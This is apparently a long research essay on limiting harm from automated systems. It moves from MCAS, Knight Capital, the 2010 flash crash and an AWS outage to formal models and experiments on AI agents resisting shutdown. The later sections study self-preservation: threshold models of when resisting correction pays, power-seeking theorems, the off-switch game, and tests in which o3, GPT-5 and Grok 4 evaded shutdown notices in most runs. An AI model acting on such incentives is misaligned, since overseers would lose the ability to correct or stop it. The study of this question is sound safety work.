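First, the software now compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The sensors on Flight 610 differed by 21 degrees, so MCAS would have switched off. This check makes a false activation much less likely, but one could still happen if both sensors had the same error. The check does not by itself reduce the harm a false activation would cause.

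The second change lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again. Pressing the trim switch now pauses MCAS without resetting it. The limit that once applied to each command now applies to the total movement during one event, meaning one rise above the threshold. A faulty signal that swung back and forth across the threshold might still look like a series of events, and the FAA describes a filter that Boeing added for oscillating signals.

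The third change is the strongest because it limits the stabilizer's position rather than how far each command can move it, as the old limit did. MCAS must stop while the elevators still have enough movement for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. If this limit works, it no longer matters how many commands came before or how long the fault has lasted.

Because this limit is in software, a fault in the flight control computer might bypass it. Boeing therefore added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two computers and shuts down erroneous trim commands. The FAA had asked for this after finding an extremely unlikely computer failure that the crew could survive only by reacting in time. The stated aim was that safe flight should not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

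Some commenters, including families of people killed on Flight 302 and a British pilots' union, wanted at least three sensor readings. With three, the software could reject a single bad reading and keep MCAS running. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the system may switch off after a failure. This seems right for limiting the damage MCAS can do, since it can't push the nose down when it is off, and a third sensor would mainly keep it available.

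### Persistence without a model of the pilots

To the pilots, MCAS must have seemed to be fighting back. It stopped whenever a pilot pressed the switch, then pushed the nose down again after the pilot let go.

The software could produce this pattern without representing the pilots. KNKT lists its inputs as whether the aircraft was in the air, the flap position, the angle of attack, the pitch rate, the airspeed and the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). The pilots' trim switch also interrupted and reset it, but the effect was the same whatever the pilots were trying to do. The five-second wait was fixed. MCAS did not push harder when the pilots resisted more, and it could not learn from the captain's corrections that a longer wait or a smaller movement might have gone unnoticed.

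On the previous flight, the pilots moved two cutout switches, which disconnected the trim motor from both the software and their own trim switches. The flight recorder then logged one more automatic nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move. When the crew later reconnected the motor, the automatic movements started again. They disconnected the motor a second time, and again the last command had no effect.

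Once the crew had switched off power to the stabilizer motor, MCAS could only repeat a command that the motor could not carry out. It had no other way to move the stabilizer and could not search for one. A system capable of objective-driven resistance might have tried to reach the elevators through the autopilot, or acted before the crew reached the switches. Cutting the power did not undo the movements MCAS had already made, so the crew had to reposition the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel beside their seats, which they used for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

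## How damage spreads beyond the actuator: amplification and identical copies

The motor on Flight 610 changed the stabilizer's angle by only a few degrees, and the air rushing past supplied nearly all of the force that brought the aircraft down. A bound based on actuators is therefore open to the objection that a weak actuator can release a large store of energy that was already there. A match can burn down a forest, and a lever can open the gates of a dam. Money and trust can act as stores too. For example, a false fire alarm can empty a stadium because people believe it.

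### What the bound has to count

The bound still holds despite this objection, but only if it counts everything the surroundings can do in response, as the reachable set does. A match's reachable set includes a burnt forest when the forest is dry but not when it is wet. The bound therefore can't be calculated from the actuator's rating alone. Permission to edit one line in a widely used file looks modest but may carry a great deal of authority.

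The rougher bound, harm rate multiplied by time to correction, can fail badly, because the forest keeps burning after someone takes the matches away. Suppose that each dollar of damage sets off g dollars of further damage, which sets off more in the same proportion. If the system directly does D dollars of damage, the total is

D + gD + g²D + … = D / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, the surroundings double the damage, and if it is 0.9 they multiply it by ten. If g is 1 or more, the damage grows until the fuel runs out, and the size of the first spark hardly matters. A weaker actuator reduces D. A firebreak reduces g or the amount of fuel, and it works whatever started the fire.

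A bound that counts every possible response can never be wrong, so this defence of it may seem too easy. The bound is still useful where somebody knows the size of the store, such as the volume of a reservoir. Nobody has a reliable model of how a stock market responds, so the practical course there is to impose an artificial limit that works without one.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took each customer's "parent" order and sent it to the exchanges as one or more "child" orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

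Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When flagged orders reached that server, Power Peg started up and kept sending child orders, because the counter no longer stopped it when the parent order was filled.

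The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a $3.15 billion short position, and it lost over $460 million.

That is about $10.2 million a minute. At a constant rate, a cut-off after one minute would have saved about $450 million, or 98% of the loss. The constant rate is a simplification, because the final loss depended on what happened to the positions afterwards and the orders probably did not flow evenly. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC does not say when this happened. If it happened after 20 minutes and multiplied the rate of loss by eight, the first minute would have cost only about $2 million.

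The harm was large because the router had wide authority over the firm's money and because correction took so long. Amplification played a smaller part. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so its own trading probably moved some prices against it.

Staff had several chances to act sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

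A pre-trade capital limit works even if nobody notices the fault. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to have controls that would block orders exceeding a preset capital threshold. Knight had not connected the $2 million limit to any such control. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so at that rate they would have passed $2 million in under a second. That limit may have been too tight for an account that also held positions from other sources, but even a $100 million threshold would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same 7% on its positions, the loss would have been about $7 million. An SEC press release (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it.

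### The flash crash and a five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the response of other firms' programs mattered much more. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes at length the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

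High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began reselling contracts to one another. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Each resale counted towards the trading volume, so the selling program sped up.

A rough model gives an idea of the effect. If everyone else's trading stays constant, the program's sales slightly raise the volume that it responds to. Here g is 0.09, and total volume settles only about 10% above what the others trade. Now suppose that other traders resell each of the program's contracts k times. Then

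g = 0.09 × (1 + k)

The selling rule is almost harmless in a market that does not respond to it, but resales add volume. With five resales, total volume is roughly double the original amount. With nine, it is ten times the original amount, and with ten, a hundred times. With eleven, g exceeds 1 and volume grows until something else stops it. The real market was messier, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that volume during the crash ran at nearly eight times its earlier rate.

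By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in the later journal version of their study that the safeguard prevents a chain of stop orders (orders that trade automatically when the price reaches a set level) from moving the price too far. The market reopened with an auction, and the price began to recover.

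The selling program kept running after the exchange's pause. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, while the price fell, and roughly 40,000 more in the next six minutes, while the price rose. The size of the sale alone can't explain this difference, which suggests that most of the fall came from amplification.

The pause's role in the recovery is less certain. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, stated that the pause allowed traders to supply much-needed orders and ultimately led to the rally, but it was defending its own safeguard. Buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. Researchers also disagree about the trigger. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, while a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders executed immediately. The 2014 version of the study by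 Kirilenko and colleagues concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants, and it recommends short pauses with coordinated reopenings.

Other pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally bought and sold individual shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move. When many of these programs stopped at once, some shares lost their buyers and sold for as little as a penny, because the only remaining offers were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. The exchange's pause had stopped everybody's trades together and restarted them with an auction. When a firm paused on its own, it limited the damage to itself but added to everyone else's, because it removed a buyer while others carried on selling.

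Exchanges undid some of the harm by cancelling over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that paused trading in individual shares for five minutes after a 10% price move within five minutes. A later safeguard, which the industry association SIFMA (2020) describes, blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. The band is 5%, 10% or 20% either way for many shares. It prevents a sudden sale at a penny, whoever sends the order. But the average follows the market, so the band limits how fast a price can fall more than how far.

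### An empty address record at Amazon

In October 2025, a single missing entry in the Domain Name System (DNS) disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. DNS turns the name of an online service into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes automation that kept DNS records up to date for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

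One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of a second program, working independently for reliability, applied the plans. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time the copy reached DynamoDB's main record for Northern Virginia, so it replaced a newer plan with an old one. A second copy, which had just finished applying the newest plan, was clearing away old plans and deleted this one. The deletion removed every address from the record and left all three copies unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

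The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the information by 2:25 a.m. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after they had fixed the original fault.

Other automation prolonged the outage. A system that managed Amazon's physical servers had to check in with each one every few minutes, and it used DynamoDB to do so. While DynamoDB was down, the system's connections to the servers gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many connections that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added work to the queue. Engineers broke this loop by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines.

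The recovery left a backlog of network settings, so some new servers went into service before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks removed these servers as faulty, then restored them when the next check succeeded. The repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which began removing healthy capacity too. Engineers had to turn off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. According to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), the outage affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among others.

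Permission to edit a few address records carried great authority because so many services relied on them. Amplification then made the harm last much longer than the fault. Scharre would call such systems tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly causes failures in others and leaves people little time to intervene. Amazon plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer (which spreads traffic across machines) can remove after failed health checks, and to slow incoming work when a queue grows too long. Both safeguards reduce amplification, so they could help even if a different fault starts the next outage.

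### Many copies of one fault

Amazon also switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, although the outage had started in one region. That was sensible, because the same code could presumably fail the same way elsewhere.

A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical weapon, so a military has to add up the damage potential of all the copies operating at one time. Scharre calls this total the aggregate damage potential. If N copies can each do at most H of harm, the first estimate is N × H.

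Suppose that each of 1,000 machines fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there is practically no chance of all the machines failing on the same day. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is one failure a day in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

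Scharre gives the example of the first deployment of F-22 fighter jets to the Pacific, when eight jets crossed the international date line and the computers on all eight shut down. People make mistakes too, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same one.

Shared data can have the same effect as shared code. In November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare had an outage after a change to a database doubled the size of a file, which then went out to every machine in its network. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025).

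N × H can underestimate the total harm when the copies affect the same thing. Suppose two pumps can each put 1,500 litres into a basin that holds 2,000. Neither can cause a flood alone, so adding their separate harms gives zero, but together they spill 1,000 litres. It is safer to treat all the copies as one system and calculate the harm they can do together.

Backups can also share a fault. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant because they stood in low-lying areas. Installing a change gradually helps if the change itself is faulty and somebody is watching for trouble. Knight had installed its new code over several days, but this did not help because the danger lay in the old code on the server it had missed.

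A shared limit on the total is often a better safeguard. The SEC's rule applied to a firm's orders in aggregate, so all eight of Knight's servers would have drawn on the same allowance. The staff's mistake would have used up that allowance faster but would not have increased it. For weapons, limiting how many copies operate at once has a similar effect if someone has worked out how much each copy can do.

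### Severe harm with almost no capability

A system with no weapons of its own can still help start a war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Scharre notes that nobody knows how they would have treated a report of an attack. The satellites could only send information, but people relied on that information to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

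In principle, a system with almost no capability can start severe harm. People may already have built up energy, money or trust that a simple fault can release if there is no effective limit in between. Petrov's judgment acted as such a limit. Knight's router only had to repeat an ordinary action, and Amazon's automation only had to delete a record.

Crude systems spread damage only when their surroundings happen to allow it, because they cannot search for a store to release or plan a way to reach it. Engineers therefore have a good chance of protecting a store they know about. If Knight had connected its router to a capital limit that worked, Power Peg might still have sent orders all morning, but the limit would have rejected them.

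## Why an objective gives a system reason to resist correction, and what foresight adds

Power Peg could not look for a way around a capital limit, but a system that chooses actions by predicting their results may be able to. If it would achieve its objective better without being corrected, it has a reason to avoid correction. A small model shows when that reason is strong enough for the system to act on it.

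### One decision about whether to resist

Suppose an agent earns a reward of r at every step while it is running. The reward is whatever the agent actually pursues, which may differ from what its developers rewarded in training. Later rewards count for less, and each step of delay multiplies their present value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent expects an operator to switch it off at step k. It will earn the rewards before step k in any case, so its stake in staying on is

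γᵏr + γᵏ⁺¹r + … = γᵏr / (1 − γ)

Resisting costs the agent c, in the same units, and works with probability p. The agent gains by resisting when

p × γᵏr / (1 − γ) > c

The table uses r = 1, k = 5 and c = 2.

| γ | Stake in staying on | Chance of success above which resisting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | never pays |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | never pays |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 15.5 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95 | 2.1% |
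| 0.999 | 995 | 0.2% |

An agent with γ = 0.5 discounts rewards after step 5 so heavily that it would not give up 2 units of reward even for a certain escape. With γ = 0.99, it would give up the same amount for a one-in-40 chance of escape.

Greater capability raises p and usually lowers c, but an agent's behaviour changes abruptly. As an agent with γ = 0.9 improves, its chance of escaping might rise from 5% to 33% without changing its behaviour. Just above 34%, it starts to resist. An operator who tested it at 30% would have found it cooperative. Across many agents and jobs, the share that resist could still rise smoothly, because c and the deadline vary, and the threshold varies with them.

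Foresight gives later results more weight, which the model represents as a higher γ, and it lets the agent predict the correction. If the agent with γ = 0.99 looks only four steps ahead, it can't foresee the shutdown at step 5, so resisting looks like a pure loss. If it looks six steps ahead, it foresees losing two rewards, but together they are worth only 1.9, which is less than the cost of resisting. If it looks seven steps ahead, it resists when its chance of success is above 71%. With no limit on how far it looks ahead, it resists when that chance is above 2.1%.

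As with the Go program, looking further ahead makes no difference if the agent cannot represent the shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program whose goals have no effect on whether it shuts down.

The model makes strong assumptions: the agent cares only about r, a successful escape is permanent, and the operator's decision to switch the agent off carries no information about whether it is doing harm. Critics of the theory mostly object that real agents may care about other things too, and may learn something from the operator's decision.

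### When the task has an end

Many AI agents have a job to finish rather than an endless stream of reward. Suppose an agent gets 100 for completing a task at step 10, and nothing before or after. If the operator plans to stop it before then and γ is 0.99, the gain from resisting at the start is

0.99¹⁰ × 100p − c, or about 90p − c

With c = 2, this agent does better by resisting once p exceeds about 2.2%, almost the same threshold as for the agent with endless rewards. Someone watching both agents for the first ten steps might not be able to tell them apart.

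The two agents differ once the task is over. If the operator plans the shutdown for step 20, the task agent has no stake in avoiding it, and resisting would only reduce its reward by c. The agent with endless rewards still has a stake of about 82. Both might take an administrator's password at step 3 because it helps with their work, but at step 11 only the agent with endless rewards has a reason to keep it. This formally distinguishes a reckless agent from one that protects its long-term position.

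A reckless agent does not need much patience to resist strongly. With γ = 0.8, the agent with endless rewards never resisted. At the start, the task agent with the same γ values its reward of 100 at about 10.7, and resists if its chance of success is above 19%. By step 9, the reward is one step away and worth 80, so a chance above 2.5% is enough. The agent therefore has the most to lose when an operator interrupts a nearly finished job.

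The agent has less at stake if someone else will finish the work. Suppose it wants the task done by anyone, and the operator has a replacement that will complete it on time with 98% probability. Even an escape that is sure to succeed adds only about 1.8 to the agent's expected value, which is less than the 2 it would lose by trying.

Some tasks sound limited but never end. "Keep the website online" gives an agent the same kind of stake as the endless stream does, and "finish the report and make sure nobody changes it" may do so too.

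### Why so many goals would do

The calculation is the same whatever the reward is for. This is the basis of Omohundro and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that survival and resources help with almost any objective. In Omohundro's 2008 version, as summarised in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), even a robot that is indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal. The paper also cites Stuart Russell's shorter version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

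In his 2012 statement of the thesis, Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds it plausible that some items on Bostrom's list would be this useful, but denies that it follows that many agents will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try, because the money is not worth the time it would take. Likewise, in the model, staying on has value to the agent whenever its stake is above zero, but resisting is rational only if the stake multiplied by p exceeds c.

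Gallow also doubts that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent does not want, and according to Bostrom himself, intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. This is a good objection to the assumption that capability lowers c, and the model can take it into account by splitting the cost in two. Let c be the effort of resisting, such as time and computing power, and let a be the agent's aversion to resisting or to its side effects. Resisting then pays when

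p × stake > c + a

Skill reduces the effort but doesn't necessarily reduce the aversion, and p cannot exceed 1. If the stake is 95 and the aversion is 100, the agent will leave the switch alone no matter how capable it becomes. So resistance grows with capability only in agents whose aversion is smaller than their stake.

Gallow goes further and asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. This includes the choice between staying on and shutting down, since random desires are as likely to favour a world without the agent as a world with it. But Gallow finds three weaker tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep the same desires, and to keep more choices open for later. Only the tendency to keep the same desires matches Bostrom's list, and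 Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The best reply is that developers do not pick desires at random. They train agents to do work, and the work usually stops when the agent does. Gallow accepts that training for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also challenges critics of the random sample to say which distribution they would use instead. For agents trained to finish tasks, it would presumably be one that leans heavily towards finishing tasks. Gallow's own example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk quickly, fits the finite-task model well. The agent has no reason to hoard resources, but it does have a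 reason to avoid being stopped on the way.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replace the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" with a count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. An action is better for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

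In a simple example, an agent at a junction chooses between two doors. One leads to shutdown. The other leads to a corridor and then to three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of the rooms forever. Shutdown, the corridor and the three rooms each have a different reward, and the five rewards are assigned at random. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with the corridor, so it chooses shutdown in half of the possible assignments. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward ignores the corridor and compares shutdown with all three rooms, so it chooses shutdown in only a quarter. With 999 rooms, it would choose shutdown in one assignment out of 1,000. In this example, the bias against shutdown comes entirely from foresight.

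Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a broad class of environments. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

They prove their theorems for agents that behave optimally in finite environments, but only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying the theorems to real models.

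Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best place is in Dreamland for nine of every 12 shuffles. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to go there. A sensible agent would probably see that the nine states are much the same and ignore their number. But if the number of states does not matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why the number of rooms should decide whether an agent avoids shutdown.

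Thorstad also argues that the count reveals little about any particular agent. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the person's values would favour one of the crimes, yet the person was never likely to have those values. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

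Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the theory to goals that an agent learns in training. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that their argument treats every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. But a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

These objections seem right about probability. The theorems establish that very many conceivable goals favour avoiding shutdown, but they can't show how likely training is to produce one of them. The threshold model avoids the problem because it starts from an agent that already has a particular objective.

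### When the operator might know better

So far, the agent has lost its future when an operator decides to press the switch, and has learned nothing from that decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much changes if the agent's objective is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide. Suppose the robot believes that the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 8, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving its switch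 in working order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

But if the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below a third. If the robot becomes 98% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the robot waits only for someone who is wrong less than about 4% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for an imperfectly rational person, where the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

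A robot may therefore stop deferring as it becomes more capable, even if its motives are good. This may do no harm if its confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it will be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

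The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. The result also does not help with an agent that only wants to finish its task, because such an agent does not treat an operator's disapproval as evidence that finishing would be a mistake.

### Designing an agent that leaves the button alone

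In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked what it would take to build a "corrigible" agent. In Thorstad's summary, such an agent would tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, would not manipulate or deceive its programmers, would tend to repair broken safety measures, and would preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed. Soares and colleagues tried adjusting the agent's objective to cancel its incentive to stay on. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

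Thornley works on a narrower problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof needs six conditions:

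- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It predicts what it would get or choose at the next step, and uses these predictions in its present choice.
- It does not mind manipulating the button as such.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
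- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.

This requires the agent to look only one step ahead, and Thornley doubts that an agent unable to do so would be useful. The result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a useful agent will usually have a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life, and always prefers more facts to fewer in a life of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank any two options, possibly as equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of life to the other.

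This argument assumes that manipulating the button takes no time or resources, but in practice it would. Thornley therefore proves that patient agents will sometimes give up some of what they value to manipulate it. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. This requires little patience, since γ only has to exceed about 0.495 in the threshold model. Under some further conditions, the agent will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover 101 then. More patient agents are generally more useful, and they will also give up more to keep control of the button.

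Thornley treats the theorems as a guide to possible solutions, because a safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions. The agent could be trained to dislike manipulating the button, but this aversion might be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the operator, make threats or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity much larger than any in training.

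Another approach is to train agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments in which such agents collected coins in a simple grid and chose at random whether to prolong the game. They did nearly as well as possible for the length of game they ended up with. But in Thorstad's example, a longer game offers more coins, and these agents prolong it only about half the time, less often than an ordinary agent would. Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax, and there is no limit on how large it could be.

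### Whether an agent would resist in a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some agents will resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes the inference that this leads to catastrophe. A real agent may have many goals. Staying on could help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, and an existential catastrophe would ruin many goals. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy its competitors.

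In the model, these are arguments that the aversion a will be large when the stakes for humanity are high, and none of the theorems rules this out. Anyone who argues that capable agents would resist correction even when the result is catastrophic must therefore also assume either that the agent gives human welfare little weight or that something else outweighs it. Thorstad is right that this assumption needs its own defence.

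Thorstad also thinks that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would normally prefer to keep running might prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is a sign that carrying on could do great harm. Thornley's proof does not include such a request.

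One good reply is that an unexplained request to stop may be weak evidence of danger. If operators stop agents thousands of times for maintenance or to save money, and only once to prevent a disaster, an agent has little reason to take such a request as a sign of disaster. The other good reply is that an agent can cause a catastrophe without ever accepting one. Harm adds to the aversion only if the agent both predicts it and cares about it. A reckless agent might plan its own task well and give hardly any thought to what happens outside it.

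Thorstad's evidence that models do think about such things comes partly from conversation. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but only tests of agents can show whether they act on that understanding in the middle of a long task.

Even with these objections, an agent has a reason to resist correction if two conditions hold. It must foresee that the correction would set back its objective, and its chance of escaping the correction, multiplied by its stake, must outweigh the effort of resisting and its aversion to doing so. More capability can make resistance worthwhile, but not if the aversion is strong enough. Operators can influence most of these factors to some extent. They can make escape harder, arrange for someone else to finish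 the work, and explain why the agent has to stop, though the explanation will only help if the agent cares about the reason.

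## What tests show about resistance in more capable models

The threshold model predicts that, of two agents with the same aims and the same aversion to resisting, the more capable one will resist correction at least as often. Researchers have tested for resistance by interrupting language models mid-task. In the best-known of these tests, the most capable models resisted the most, but it is hard to tell whether capability was the reason.

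### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. In Thorstad's account of the study, each model had to ask for the next problem when it finished one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

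An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

The first result fits the prediction, but capability can't easily explain the second. All three models had shown that they could get past the shutdown, and they did so at similar rates without the instruction. In the threshold model's terms, the instruction seems to have added a large aversion in two models and a small one in the third. Differences in training are the most likely cause. They may also explain part of the first result, since the top three models came from only two companies.

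A low rate of resistance in a weaker model is also ambiguous, because the model may be disposed to stop or may have failed to detect that it could continue.

### Confusion about priorities

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) offer a simpler explanation than a drive to survive: the user had asked the models to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. At Google DeepMind, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard that counted even a short delay before shutting down as a failure to comply.

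Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when the shutdown notice came without warning, and in 84% when the user had told it in advance to comply. When the instructions said plainly that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, even when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs.

In another version, the order to shut down arrived after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. The threshold model predicts this for an agent whose only goal is to finish its task. An agent with a strong survival drive would still have had a reason to resist after the last problem.

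Gemini may not always have believed it was resisting a real order. In a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, and its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of them.

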